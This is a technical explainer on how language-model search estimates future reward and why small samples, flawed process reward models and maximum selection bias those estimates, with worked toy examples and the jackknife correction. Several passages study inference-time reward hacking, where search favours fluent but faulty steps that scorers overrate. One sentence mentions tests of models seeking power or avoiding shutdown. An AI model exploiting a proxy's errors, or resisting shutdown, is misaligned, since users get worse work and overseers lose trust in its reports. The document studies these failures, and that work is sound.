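# Finite-sample lookahead and biased value estimates in language model search

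## How language model search estimates future reward

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and ordinary decoding commits to each token as it comes. Search methods first use extra computation to sample or score possible continuations, then favor the options whose continuations look best. How well an unfinished text will turn out can't be observed when the choice is made, so search has to estimate it. These estimates have systematic errors.

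*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy problem with invented probabilities, in which a model must answer "what is 2+2". The model can begin with PLAN, which leads to a calculation and then an answer, or with GUESS, which leads directly to an answer. It gives GUESS a probability of 0.6 and PLAN 0.4. PLAN is the better opening because the model then answers correctly with probability 0.95, compared with 0.55 after GUESS. At the first token, however, the model's output contains only the probabilities of the two openings, which favor GUESS.

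### Value, proxy reward and soft value

The *policy* is the rule that supplies the probabilities, here the model itself at some sampling setting. PLAN and GUESS are *continuations*: candidate next tokens, steps or actions, together with what may follow them. The *final reward*, r, grades the finished text, with 1 for the answer 4 and 0 for anything else. The *value* of a partial text s is the average final reward when the policy completes it:

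V(s) = E[r | s]

So PLAN has value 0.95, GUESS has value 0.55, and the empty page has value 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.71. *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (2024) defines value the same way, as the expected terminal reward when a policy continues from a given state. The value therefore depends on the policy as well as the text. A stronger model might answer correctly after GUESS nearly every time, which would raise the value of GUESS without any change to the text.

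A program can check the answer to 2+2, but most tasks have no such check while the search is running. The search instead uses a *proxy reward*, a score it can compute. This might be a trained model's rating, the share of unit tests that a program passes, or, as in Ji and colleagues' work, the probability that the language model assigns to the text. The proxy reward stands in for the quality that users want, but it may not match it.

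Many methods don't aim for the single best option. They aim to sample varied texts, with good ones turning up more often. The usual target takes the model's probability for each complete text, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales the results to sum to one. The temperature β sets how hard the reward pulls: a small β pulls hard, and a large β leaves the model almost as it was. As Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, explain, this target maximises average reward minus β times a penalty for straying from the original model. Sampling from it token by token requires, for every continuation, the average of exp(r/β) over all its possible futures. On a logarithmic scale that average is the *soft value*:

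V_soft(s) = β log E[exp(r/β) | s]

Multiplying the model's probability for each continuation by exp(V_soft/β) and rescaling gives the exact next-token distribution of the target. Using the plain value instead gives the wrong distribution, because the exponential of an average differs from the average of exponentials. With β = 0.25, the exact calculation gives PLAN a probability of 53%, while the same formula with plain values gives it 77%. The exact figure is low because a guess that lands on 4 earns full reward, and the target keeps it. The soft value approaches the plain value as β grows, and the best reward the policy could reach from s as β shrinks.

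Generating text under a hard constraint is a simple special case. The target distribution includes only texts that satisfy the constraint, and the search must estimate the probability that a partial text will end up satisfying it.

### Four ways to estimate a value

The most direct way to estimate future reward is to let the model finish the text. A *rollout* is one sampled completion, from the partial text to the end or to a fixed horizon. The search runs m rollouts from PLAN and m from GUESS and averages the rewards in each group. *Advantage-Guided Gate* (2026) gives the standard guarantee that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the average lies within √(log(2/η)/(2m)) of the true value with probability at least 1 − η. At 95% confidence, eight rollouts guarantee an error of no more than 0.48, which is larger than the gap of 0.40 between PLAN and GUESS. Guaranteeing an error of no more than 0.20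 takes 47 rollouts. This bound is a worst case and real errors are often smaller, but they also shrink with the square root of the number of rollouts, so halving the typical error takes four times as many. *VinePPO* (2024), a training method that values reasoning steps this way, used 256 rollouts per step to compute reference values that it treated as the truth. With K continuations and M rollouts from each, every decision takes K × M completions. Ji and colleagues use eight of each, which makes 64 completions per decision.

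A trained scorer replaces those completions with a prediction. A *process reward model* (PRM) reads the problem and the partial solution and returns a score for the solution so far, usually between 0 and 1. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes discriminative PRMs, which output the score directly, from generative PRMs, which write a critique before judging. A value model takes the same input and also returns a score, but its developers train it to predict the final reward. In the toy decision, a PRM trained to spot mistakes might well accept the token GUESS because it contains nothing false, while a good value model would return 0.55. The two types overlap in practice, since some PRMs learn to estimate the chance of eventual success.

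Scoring takes little compute by comparison because it needs only one call per continuation, so two here, plus the critique's tokens if the PRM is generative. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of search at inference time, proposes a rough formula in which a model's compute is twice its parameter count times the number of tokens it processes. By that formula, a scorer as large as the policy uses about as much compute to process a text as the policy uses to generate it. Eight rollouts from each opening require generating sixteen texts, while scoring requires processing two short ones. *ReST-RL* (2025) describes a hybrid method that samples one step ahead, applies a value model to each result and averages the scores. It gives a proof that this tends to have lower variance than full rollouts, but the proof relies on the strong assumption that the value model's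 errors average out to zero.

Another approach, sequential Monte Carlo, works with a population of partial texts called *particles*. It extends all the particles, weights them by a score and resamples, so that highly weighted texts multiply and the rest die out. Suppose there are sixteen particles, six starting with PLAN and ten with GUESS. If the weights equal the true values, resampling leaves about eight of each on average. The *effective sample size*, one divided by the sum of the squared normalised weights, measures how many particles carry appreciable weight. Here it is 14.9 out of 16, and it would fall to 1 if a single particle held all the weight. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) ties the ideal weighting function to the exponential of the soft value, so this approach still requires estimating values.

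*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses sixteen particles, so each round requires sixteen extensions and sixteen scores. For mathematics, it weights the particles after every block of 512 tokens, which makes at most six rounds under its length limit. It also runs two truncated rollouts per candidate when deciding whether to replace a weak duplicate. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B solved 79.0% with the full method and 71.0% when the weights depended only on the text so far. The simpler version also left out the replacement step, so the gap can't be attributed to lookahead alone.

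Finally, a search can record its results in a *search tree*, which stores partial texts as nodes, each with a visit count and a running estimate of quality. Monte Carlo tree search, the most common kind in the survey by Wei and colleagues, repeats four operations: it selects a promising node, adds new continuations below it, simulates a completion (or calls a scorer), and passes the result back up to every ancestor. On the toy decision, early simulations would go to both openings and most later ones to PLAN, with the selection rule determining how quickly that shift happens. Unlike separate batches of rollouts, tree search uses results from deep in the tree to improve the estimates near the root. Wei and colleagues list typical budgets of 16 to 128 rollouts per problem in mathematics, 16 to 64 in code and 20 to 50 for agents. Tree search is harder to run in parallel because each rollout can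 depend on the ones before it.

### Four sources of error

All of these methods produce one number for PLAN and another for GUESS, and either can be wrong for several unrelated reasons. Distinguishing these reasons is useful because a remedy for one may not fix another.

Too few samples is the most familiar. Run one rollout from each opening and the two results tie more often than not. If a coin breaks the ties, the search ends up with GUESS 30% of the time, with a perfect reward and a perfect checker. More rollouts cure this. (In some methods the noise also turns into a consistent lean, because they divide one noisy average by another.)

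Running more rollouts does not remove the bias caused by cutting them short. Suppose each rollout stops one token after the opening to save compute. After GUESS, that token is an answer, which is right 55% of the time. After PLAN, it is CALC, and no answer has appeared yet. A search that gives unfinished text a reward of zero will then tend to choose GUESS, and more rollouts only make that choice more likely. Real systems accept some of this error because full completions take a lot of compute. Ji and colleagues, for example, allow truncated rollouts and acknowledge the added bias.

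Averaging repeated scores removes random noise, but it leaves *systematic scorer error*, which recurs whenever the same kind of text comes up. Such errors can also build up over a long text. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a value function that is exact, except that it overrates every partial text ending in one particular letter by a small fraction ε. The distribution produced by token-by-token sampling then drifts away from the target distribution by an amount that grows like ε times the square root of the length, until the two have little in common.

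The last source is choosing the maximum. Suppose the search compares five openings, each exactly as good as GUESS, using two rollouts apiece. Each estimate is right on average, but there is an 83% chance that at least one opening succeeds in both rollouts. The search then picks an option worth 0.55 and records its value as 1.00. This is *selection bias*, or the optimizer's curse. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026), which studies it in beam search, traces the observation to Thrun and Schwartz, who found it in 1993 in Q-learning, a method that learns the values of actions by trial. Choosing the maximum does no harm when the estimates are exact, but when they contain errors, it tends to pick the option with the most error.

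### Exploitative continuations

An *exploitative continuation* is one whose estimated value is high because of an error in the estimate or the proxy reward, rather than true quality. The term doesn't imply intent, so it includes an opening that scored well in two rollouts by chance.

Errors in the scorer are more worrying. Suppose a proof starts from a = b and arrives at (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). One candidate next step is "cancelling the common factor, a + b = b". This step is short, confidently worded and similar to thousands of correct steps in textbooks, but it divides by zero because a − b = 0. Another candidate is the observation that both sides equal zero and that this route leads nowhere. If a PRM scores the first candidate 0.9 and the second 0.6, the search keeps the false step and builds on it.

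Current PRMs often make this kind of mistake. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, report that Qwen-PRM-7B accepts 95% of correct steps but catches only 31% of wrong ones. They attribute this partly to training data. In PRM800K, a widely used set of human-labelled solutions, 73% of the steps are correct but only 14% of the whole solutions are, so a scorer that tends to approve steps does well in training. Not every PRM has this tendency. In the same comparison, GenPRM-7B catches 74% of wrong steps but accepts barely half of the correct ones.

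In search, approving a bad step does more harm than rejecting a good one, because a wrong rejection prolongs the search while a wrong approval sends it down a bad branch. Agrawal and colleagues prove a version of this for the simplest search, which samples many complete answers and keeps one that the scorer accepts. If half of the model's answers are correct and the scorer accepts every correct answer and a fifth of the wrong ones, about 83% of the accepted answers are correct, so accuracy cannot exceed that figure however many answers the model samples. This limit does not apply to a scorer whose only errors are rejections of correct answers.

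In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested how two open PRMs respond to changes in a solution. Rewording the solution barely changed the scores, while corrupting its logic changed them unpredictably. One PRM mostly failed to detect that a solution belonged to a different question. The other detected this but was weaker at penalising false assumptions inserted into the reasoning. The researchers conclude that PRMs work as "fluency detectors". That seems a little strong, since each PRM caught some of the faults, but it does fit the faulty steps that PRMs miss.

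### Where such search is in use

Wei and colleagues survey uses of tree search in mathematics, code generation, question answering with retrieved documents, and agents that navigate websites or plan sequences of actions. Rohatgi and colleagues add text that must obey a formal rule, such as correctly nested brackets, to these applications. Wei and colleagues report gains of 10 to 40% over greedy decoding (always taking the likeliest token) when the result can be checked reliably, as with unit tests for code. This range is rough because, as they point out, published comparisons don't separate the effects of model size, scoring compute and hardware. They find that search adds little to a strong decoding baseline for open-ended writing, which no program can mark right or wrong. They also report that additional rollouts can reduce accuracy when the scorer tracks correctness only weakly.

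## Why small samples mislead the choice between continuations

A better scorer would prevent some of these failures, but it would not remove selection bias. Even if the reward is exactly what users want and every rollout is a fair sample, the true value of the continuation with the highest estimate will usually be lower than that estimate. The search can overestimate a continuation's value and still choose well, and it often does.

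### Fair estimates and an inflated winner

Suppose a search compares eight continuations, each of which leads to a correct answer exactly half the time, and runs eight rollouts from each. A given continuation averages four successes in eight, so its estimate is unbiased. But the search keeps the highest of the eight estimates. The chance that no continuation gets more than four successes is 2.7%, and in 71% of searches the winner has six or more. On average the winner has 5.97 successes, so it appears to succeed about 75% of the time, although its true rate is 50%.

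James Smith and Robert Winkler, who study decision analysis at Duke University, named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their main examples and gives a short proof that the effect is general. Write v for an option's true value and v̂ for its estimate. Let w be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

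v̂(w) − v(w) ≥ v̂(w) − v(b) ≥ v̂(b) − v(b)

The first step holds because no option is truly better than b, and the second because no estimate is higher than w's. If the estimates are unbiased, the last term averages zero, so the winner's error averages zero or more. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normally distributed or independent.

Taking the winner's estimate at face value is still a common mistake. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) collected 55 papers on data-driven decision-making from the past decade of *Management Science*. All but two evaluated their decision rules with a method that can inflate estimates in this way.

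Machine learning researchers had encountered this problem earlier. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, studied Q-learning with neural networks and similar approximators, whose errors come from imperfect generalisation rather than sampling. They assumed that errors were spread evenly between −ε and +ε and that all n actions had equal value. The highest estimate then exceeds the true value by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, before discounting. For five actions, this is two thirds of ε. Q-learning uses each maximum to compute the next estimate, so the excess can build up. In one of their simulated robot experiments, learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1.

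### How large the excess is

For rollouts, a standard argument gives the approximate size. Let σ be the standard deviation of the reward from one rollout. The average of M rollouts then has standard deviation s = σ/√M. Treat the errors of the K estimates as normal with mean zero, and call the largest of them E_max. For any positive number t, exp(t·E_max) is one of the K terms exp(t·error), so it can't exceed their sum. Each term averages exp(t²s²/2), which gives

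E[exp(t·E_max)] ≤ K·exp(t²s²/2)

The exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials. (This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which also causes a bias in the soft value.) So exp(t·E[E_max]) obeys the same limit, and taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[E_max] ≤ (ln K)/t + t·s²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln K)/s, where it equals

s·√(2 ln K) = σ·√(2 ln K / M)

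In this formula, the excess depends much less on the number of options, K, than on the number of rollouts, M. Squaring K raises the excess by the same factor as halving M.

The formula is an upper limit that becomes accurate only when K is very large. For eight options with eight rollouts and σ = 0.5, it gives an excess of 0.36 and an apparent success rate of 86%, when the correct figure is 75%. Most of that discrepancy comes from the factor √(2 ln K), as a comparison with the exact average for independent normal errors shows:

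| Options (K) | Exact excess, in units of s | √(2 ln K) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.04 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

With the exact factor, the estimate for the eight continuations is 0.50 + 1.42 × 0.177 = 0.75, which is correct. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) makes the same point about K = 4, where the approximation is more than 50% larger than the exact value. The approximation also doesn't account for the upper limit on a pass/fail reward, so with eight rollouts per continuation and 55 or more such continuations, it puts the winner's apparent success rate above 100%.

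Correlation between the errors also shrinks the excess. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options, where the analyst is equally likely to overrate or underrate each one by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the winner's estimate is right on average. Similarly, a PRM that overrates every attempt at a problem does no harm when a search compares attempts at that problem.

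The other condition is a real difference in value between the options. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) explains that a simulation error led the original paper to overstate how much this helps. For three options spaced one standard deviation of noise apart, the excess is 0.54 standard deviations, where the original paper had 0.22. At two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21, where the paper had 0.05. With eight rollouts per continuation, the first case corresponds to three continuations with success rates of roughly 32%, 50% and 68%. The search can choose fairly well here, picking the best continuation about 73% of the time, and still overstate the winner's success rate by around 10 points.

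Value estimates can also be inflated without leading to a bad choice. The inflation is largest when the options have equal value, but then every choice is equally good.

### When the choice survives the noise

If every option's error comes independently from the same distribution, a truly better option is at least as likely to get the top score as a worse one. In any case where the worse option wins, swapping the two options' errors would give the better option the larger error as well as the higher value, so it would win instead. The swapped case is as probable as the original. The top-scored option is therefore at least as good, on average, as one picked at random, for any number of options and any amount of noise.

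With normal noise the result is stronger. Suppose the policy produces independent candidates whose true values are normal with mean m and standard deviation d, and the estimates add independent normal noise with standard deviation s. Let κ be the exact factor from the table. The winner's estimate averages m + κ√(d² + s²). Only a fraction d²/(d² + s²) of its lead over the mean is real, so its true value averages

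m + κ·d²/√(d² + s²)

Because κ grows with the number of candidates, so does the true value of the winner. Hu and Tang prove this as part of their model of self-improving agents and note that breeders have long used the same equation to predict the gain from selecting the best animals. With a mean of 0.50, a spread in true value of 0.10 and noise of 0.177 (about what eight rollouts give), the averages are:

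| Candidates | Reported value of winner | True value of winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| 32 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

Noise makes the search less useful but not harmful. Although more than three quarters of the apparent gain at 32 candidates is false, the search still finds a better continuation than it would with eight.

Real pass/fail rollouts aren't all equally noisy, since a continuation that succeeds half the time gives more variable results than one that nearly always succeeds. The conclusion still holds if the candidates are independent draws from the policy and each gets the same number of rollouts, because more observed successes then always imply a higher expected success rate. Adding candidates raises the highest success count, so it can't lower the average true value of the winner. The claim that small samples favour exploitative continuations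 is therefore wrong about the quality of the choice in what is probably the most common textbook picture of lookahead.

Hu and Tang have some evidence that the equal-noise model describes real systems. They had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, picked the rewrite that scored best on a small test set, and measured it again on other questions. With 16 test items, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured advantage over its rivals was real, depending on the setting. Across test sets of 8 to 256 items, the equal-noise model's predictions of this fraction were off by 0.064 on average. That is good agreement for such a simple model, although it overstated how reliable the scores were in settings where a few rewrites were disastrous.

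When the estimates are equally noisy, correcting the winner's reported value need not change which continuation is chosen. Shrinking all the estimates towards their mean by the same fraction lowers the winner's estimate but keeps the ranking the same. Running fresh rollouts from the winner after choosing it also corrects its estimate without changing the choice. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) uses one set of samples to choose an action and another to value it. This can underestimate the value of the best action because the chosen action may not be the best one.

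*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* also assumes normal noise of equal size, but it derives a beam width beyond which search is expected to do harm. Its conclusion differs from the equal-noise result because it assumes exactly one correct candidate however large the pool becomes, so every added candidate is wrong. If the correct candidate is better by one standard deviation of noise, the search finds it 76% of the time in a pool of two and 26% of the time in a pool of sixteen, where a random pick would be right only 6% of the time. If the policy instead produces correct steps at a steady rate, a larger pool contains more of them and the decline disappears. The one-correct-candidate assumption is deliberately pessimistic, and it suits problems where correct steps are so rare that extra sampling seldom finds another.

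### Unequal noise

The swapping argument fails when some options have noisier estimates than others. Suppose sound continuations have a true value of 0.6 and flawed ones have a true value of 0.4. Both kinds of estimate are unbiased, but their standard deviations are 0.05 for sound continuations and 0.3 for flawed ones. If the search compares one of each, it picks the flawed continuation about a quarter of the time, which is still better than choosing at random.

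With ten of each, the highest estimate among the sound continuations averages about 0.68, and the highest among the flawed ones about 0.86. A flawed continuation is now chosen roughly 85% of the time, and the average true value of the choice falls to 0.43, below the 0.50 that a random pick would give. The turning point is at about three of each, where the two kinds are chosen equally often.

The search selects for variability as well as quality. A noisy group has more members at both extremes, and taking the maximum ignores the low extreme. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a limiting example in which true quality is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy reward equals quality plus unbiased noise of variance 4 for options with quality between −1 and 1, and equals quality exactly for the rest. Among options whose proxy reward exceeds a very high threshold,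 average quality returns to 0, the same as with no selection. Excellent options exist, but middling options with large errors reach such scores much more often.

Noise can be unequal in search for at least two reasons. A scorer may be more erratic on unusual reasoning than on textbook reasoning, or the search may give some options far more rollouts than others, as tree search does by design. For pass/fail rewards, the errors of 0.05 and 0.3 in the example correspond to about 96 rollouts for each sound continuation and fewer than three for each flawed one. If the noise comes from sampling, more rollouts for the options that received few will correct the imbalance. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty (pessimism) can also help, provided that the search tracks which estimates are uncertain.

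### Rare harm

Small samples mislead most directly when a continuation is usually good but occasionally very bad. Suppose an agent is choosing between a careful action, which is always worth 0.5, and a risky one. The risky action always gives a reward of 1, but in 5% of completions it also does harm worth −30, so its expected value is 1 − 0.05 × 30 = −0.5.

Eight rollouts of the risky action all miss the harm with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%. The action's estimate is then 1.0, and the search chooses it. Otherwise, the estimate is −2.75 or lower. The estimate is unbiased because it averages exactly −0.5, the action's true value, but it is too high about two times in three. Even with only two options, the search does worse than a coin toss. It needs 14 rollouts per action to do better than chance, and 59 to choose the risky action less than 5% of the time. With ten such risky actions, at least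 one almost always shows no harm in its eight rollouts.

This case best fits the claim that small samples favour exploitative continuations. It requires a reward that reflects the harm when it occurs, and outcomes skewed enough that a typical small sample looks better than the true average. The opposite skew causes the opposite error. For example, an approach to a proof that usually fails but occasionally solves the whole problem will look worthless in most sets of eight rollouts. Small samples therefore tend to favour continuations with rare, large losses over those with rare, large gains, whether or not the reward is flawed.

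A small sample with no harm is also weak evidence that harm is rare. If none of eight rollouts causes harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harm is 31%.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies a related problem in testing models before release. A developer might try a few hundred or a few thousand queries, while the released model may answer billions. The researchers measured each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a sampled answer shows the bad behaviour, instead of recording whether the behaviour occurred. For a specific harmful output, they could compute this from the model's token probabilities without waiting for the output to occur. A query that has never produced harm may turn out to have a probability of one in ten thousand, which a count of zero would not reveal.

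To extrapolate, the method converts each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that far enough into the tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score decreases linearly with that score. The method fits this line using the ten highest scores and extends it to the number of queries expected after release.

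For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time, and 72% of the time over a wider range of sample sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. This matters because underestimates are the dangerous kind of error here. The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though these answers may not predict what a model does in open-ended work.

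Jones and colleagues did not test the method inside a search, and it wouldn't transfer directly. It needs at least a hundred or so queries, and its results vary with which queries are in the test set. It also assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones, whereas a search picks unusual continuations by design. Computing probabilities instead of counting events seems to be the most useful part for lookahead. This works only for harmful actions that the agent designer can name in advance. For those, the search can read the model's probability of taking the action at each step of a rollout, so eight rollouts give much more information about a 5% risk than counting would.

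### Heavy-tailed errors

An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* when the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows. Suppose a scorer is exact except that once in a thousand texts, regardless of quality, a glitch adds 10 points. True quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average true quality of the highest-scoring text is 1.41 with 8 candidates and 2.27 with 100, but only 1.37 with 1,000, because a pool that large usually contains a glitch. This example shows how a rare large error can outweigh real differences in quality, although a fixed glitch isn't heavy-tailed in the strict sense.

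Kwa and colleagues model the proxy reward as true quality plus an independent error and consider options whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. They prove that if the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper bound, the average quality of those options grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average instead returns to that of a randomly picked option. This happens because very high scores then almost always come from a huge error, which is independent of quality.

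The same researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. Its scores for random token strings were harder to classify. Both reward models were fairly small, and sampling reveals little about the far tail, so the result is reassuring only for searches of modest size.

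A search that samples from the policy also rarely draws outputs from the tail of the reward distribution. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a wide class of tails, the expected proxy reward of the best of n samples grows no faster than a power of log n. Training against a reward model has no such built-in limit because it can directly raise the probability of extreme outputs. The bound applies to the proxy reward and does not guarantee that true quality rises with it.

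### Errors that the search can find

Independence is the assumption that real scorers are most likely to break. Kwa and colleagues point out that light-tailed, independent errors cannot explain why true quality fell under strong optimisation in 2023 experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues. They suggest that the error depends on features of the text, so optimising for high scores introduces features that users dislike. The PRMs that reward fluent but faulty steps fit this description.

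Choosing the top-scored of many continuations can be worse than choosing one at random, even if the scorer orders 95% of them perfectly. In a simple example, all the continuations that a policy might produce are ranked by proxy reward, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. True quality equals rank, except that the top 5% are fluent nonsense with quality 0. A single random continuation has an average quality of 0.45. Choosing the top-scored of four raises the average to 0.62, the highest for any number of candidates. With 14 candidates the average is 0.43, already worse than no search, and with 32 it is 0.18.

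More rollouts would not help against a systematic scorer error like this one. A small pool of candidates does offer protection, since four candidates include any of the nonsense only 19% of the time. A small sample of rollouts per candidate hurts by making the estimates noisier, but a small sample of candidates can help by making the search less likely to encounter the scorer's mistakes.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways true quality can change as selection gets stronger: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. The pattern depends on how true quality varies with proxy reward, especially where proxy reward is highest. A scorer's average accuracy on ordinary samples is a poor guide to that region, because few ordinary samples score that high.

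### Soft values that come out too low

Not every small-sample bias is upward. The obvious way to estimate the soft value, β log E[exp(r/β)], is to average exp(r/β) over M rollouts, take the logarithm and multiply by β. The average inside the logarithm is unbiased. But the logarithm curves downwards, so an overestimate of the average raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it. By Jensen's inequality the estimate is therefore too low on average. When M is large, the shortfall is about

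β·Var[exp(r/β)] / (2M·E[exp(r/β)]²)

The GUESS opening from the 2+2 problem, which leads to a correct answer 55% of the time, has a soft value of 0.854 at β = 0.25. With one rollout, the logarithm undoes the exponential, so the estimate is the reward itself and averages 0.55, the plain value. The average rises to 0.71 with two rollouts and 0.84 with eight. PLAN, which succeeds 95% of the time, has a soft value of 0.987, and its estimate averages 0.95 with one rollout. The shortfall is much larger for GUESS because its outcomes vary more, so in this example small samples favour the steadier option.

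That preference isn't always an advantage. A soft value gives most of its weight to the best outcomes, and a small sample will usually miss them when they are rare. It will therefore usually undervalue an opening with a 5% chance of leading to an excellent solution, just as it will one with a 5% chance of leading to a text that the scorer wrongly rates highly.

A search can avoid this bias by using the averages of exp(r/β) directly instead of taking their logarithm. It still has to divide these averages by a noisy total to get probabilities, which introduces a ratio bias that the jackknife can reduce.

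The highest estimate can also be too high on average, even though each estimate is biased downward. If a search compares eight openings like GUESS with eight rollouts each, each soft value is too low by 0.015 on average, but the highest of the eight values is 0.94 on average, which is 0.09 too high.

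## Rollouts for power sampling and the jackknife correction

Dividing one noisy average by another causes bias, even if the search never picks the highest estimate. This bias matters in *power sampling*, where the proxy reward is the probability the model gives to a complete text, so the method needs no trained scorer or answer key. Ji and colleagues use rollouts to estimate how good each option's continuations are, and reduce the bias with a statistical technique called the jackknife.

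### The power distribution

Let p(x) be the model's probability for a complete text x. The *power distribution* raises this to a power α above one and rescales the results to sum to one:

π(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(y)^α

The sum covers every complete text y. With α = 4, the setting in Ji and colleagues' main experiments, a 2:1 ratio between the probabilities of two texts becomes 16:1.

Low-temperature sampling is similar, but it applies the power to one token at a time and rescales after each token. In the 2+2 problem, the four possible texts are PLAN followed by the answer 4 (probability 0.38), PLAN followed by 5 (0.02), GUESS followed by 4 (0.33) and GUESS followed by 5 (0.27). GUESS is the more likely opening, but its probability is split almost evenly between two answers, so the most likely complete text begins with PLAN. In low-temperature sampling, PLAN's probability depends only on the probabilities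 of the two openings and is 0.4⁴/(0.4⁴ + 0.6⁴) = 0.165. Under the power distribution, it is 0.548.

The difficulty is that the sum over complete texts is far too long to compute. In 2025 Aayush Karan and Yilun Du got around this with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which revises a draft repeatedly. As Ji and colleagues describe it, the sampler regenerates part of the text and then accepts or rejects the new version. In the standard form of this method, the chance of accepting a new text x′ in place of x is the smaller of 1 and

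[p(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′ | x)]

where q is the probability of proposing one text when starting from the other. The unknown sum cancels out of this fraction. With enough revisions the drafts follow the power distribution, but each revision has to wait for the one before it. If the sampler stops early, its output still resembles the low-temperature proposals that it started from. Particle methods can aim at the same distribution.

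### Estimating a token's futures

Ji and colleagues instead work out what low-temperature sampling leaves out. The probability of a text is the probability of its next token a, multiplied by the probability of the rest of the text given a. Raising this product to the power α and adding up all the texts that begin with a gives p(a)^α · ζ(a), where

ζ(a) = Σ p(rest | a)^α

The sum covers every way of finishing the text after a. The exact next-token probability is therefore

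π(a) = p(a)^α ζ(a) / Σ p(b)^α ζ(b)

where the sum is over all possible next tokens b. Low-temperature sampling is the same formula with every ζ set to 1.

The factor ζ is large when the model puts most of its probability on one ending and small when it spreads it over many. It is 0.95⁴ + 0.05⁴ = 0.815 for PLAN and 0.55⁴ + 0.45⁴ = 0.133 for GUESS. This sixfold advantage outweighs PLAN's lower starting probability.

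Rollouts can estimate ζ because the model generates each ending with probability p(rest | a). Sampling therefore supplies one of the α factors, and the estimate only needs to average the others:

ζ̂(a) = (1/M) Σ p(restᵣ | a)^(α−1)

where rest₁ to rest_M are M independent rollouts from a. This average is unbiased for any M. It is also a soft value in disguise: if the reward is the log-probability of the ending and β is 1/(α − 1), the soft value of a is β log ζ(a).

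The search puts these estimates into the formula for π(a) and draws the next token from the resulting probabilities. Because it draws a token instead of taking the top-scored one, this step avoids the selection bias that comes from choosing a maximum. If one set of rollouts gives PLAN a probability of 0.50 and another gives it 0.60, the two together produce PLAN 55% of the time. Over many runs, the chance of choosing PLAN is the average of its estimated probability, so random errors in the probabilities distort the output only if they bias that average.

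### Why the ratio is biased

Let X be the exact weight of PLAN, 0.4⁴ × ζ(PLAN), and let Y be the exact weight of GUESS. The rollouts give unbiased estimates of both, but the search needs X/(X + Y), and the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages. Write v_X and v_Y for the variance of each weight when it is estimated from a single rollout. A second-order expansion of the ratio gives a bias of about

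(X·v_Y − Y·v_X) / (M·(X + Y)³)

This shrinks in proportion to 1/M, as Ji and colleagues prove for the general case. The formula also shows that noise in an option's own weight lowers its average probability, just as it lowers an estimated soft value, while noise in the competing weight raises it. So when M is large, the bias lowers the average probability of the option whose variance is larger relative to its weight, whereas choosing a maximum tends to favour noisy options.

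With very few rollouts, this approximation can even get the direction wrong. The 2+2 problem is small enough to check by listing every possible set of rollouts. The table gives the average probabilities of PLAN from this check, which are not from Ji and colleagues' paper. The exact probability is 0.5484.

| Rollouts per option | Plain ratio | Jackknife |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5415 | – |
| 2 | 0.5480 | 0.5544 |
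| 3 | 0.5485 | 0.5495 |
| 8 | 0.5485 | 0.5484 |

With one rollout, the search slightly favours GUESS, the shortcut, because 5% of the rollouts from PLAN end in the improbable answer 5, and when that happens PLAN's estimated weight is almost zero. This bias nearly disappears with two rollouts and reverses with three. The reversal agrees with the formula, which gives a bias of about 0.0018/M in favour of PLAN. The example therefore offers little support for the idea that small samples favour shortcuts, since the bias towards GUESS is always less than one percentage point and occurs only with one or two rollouts.

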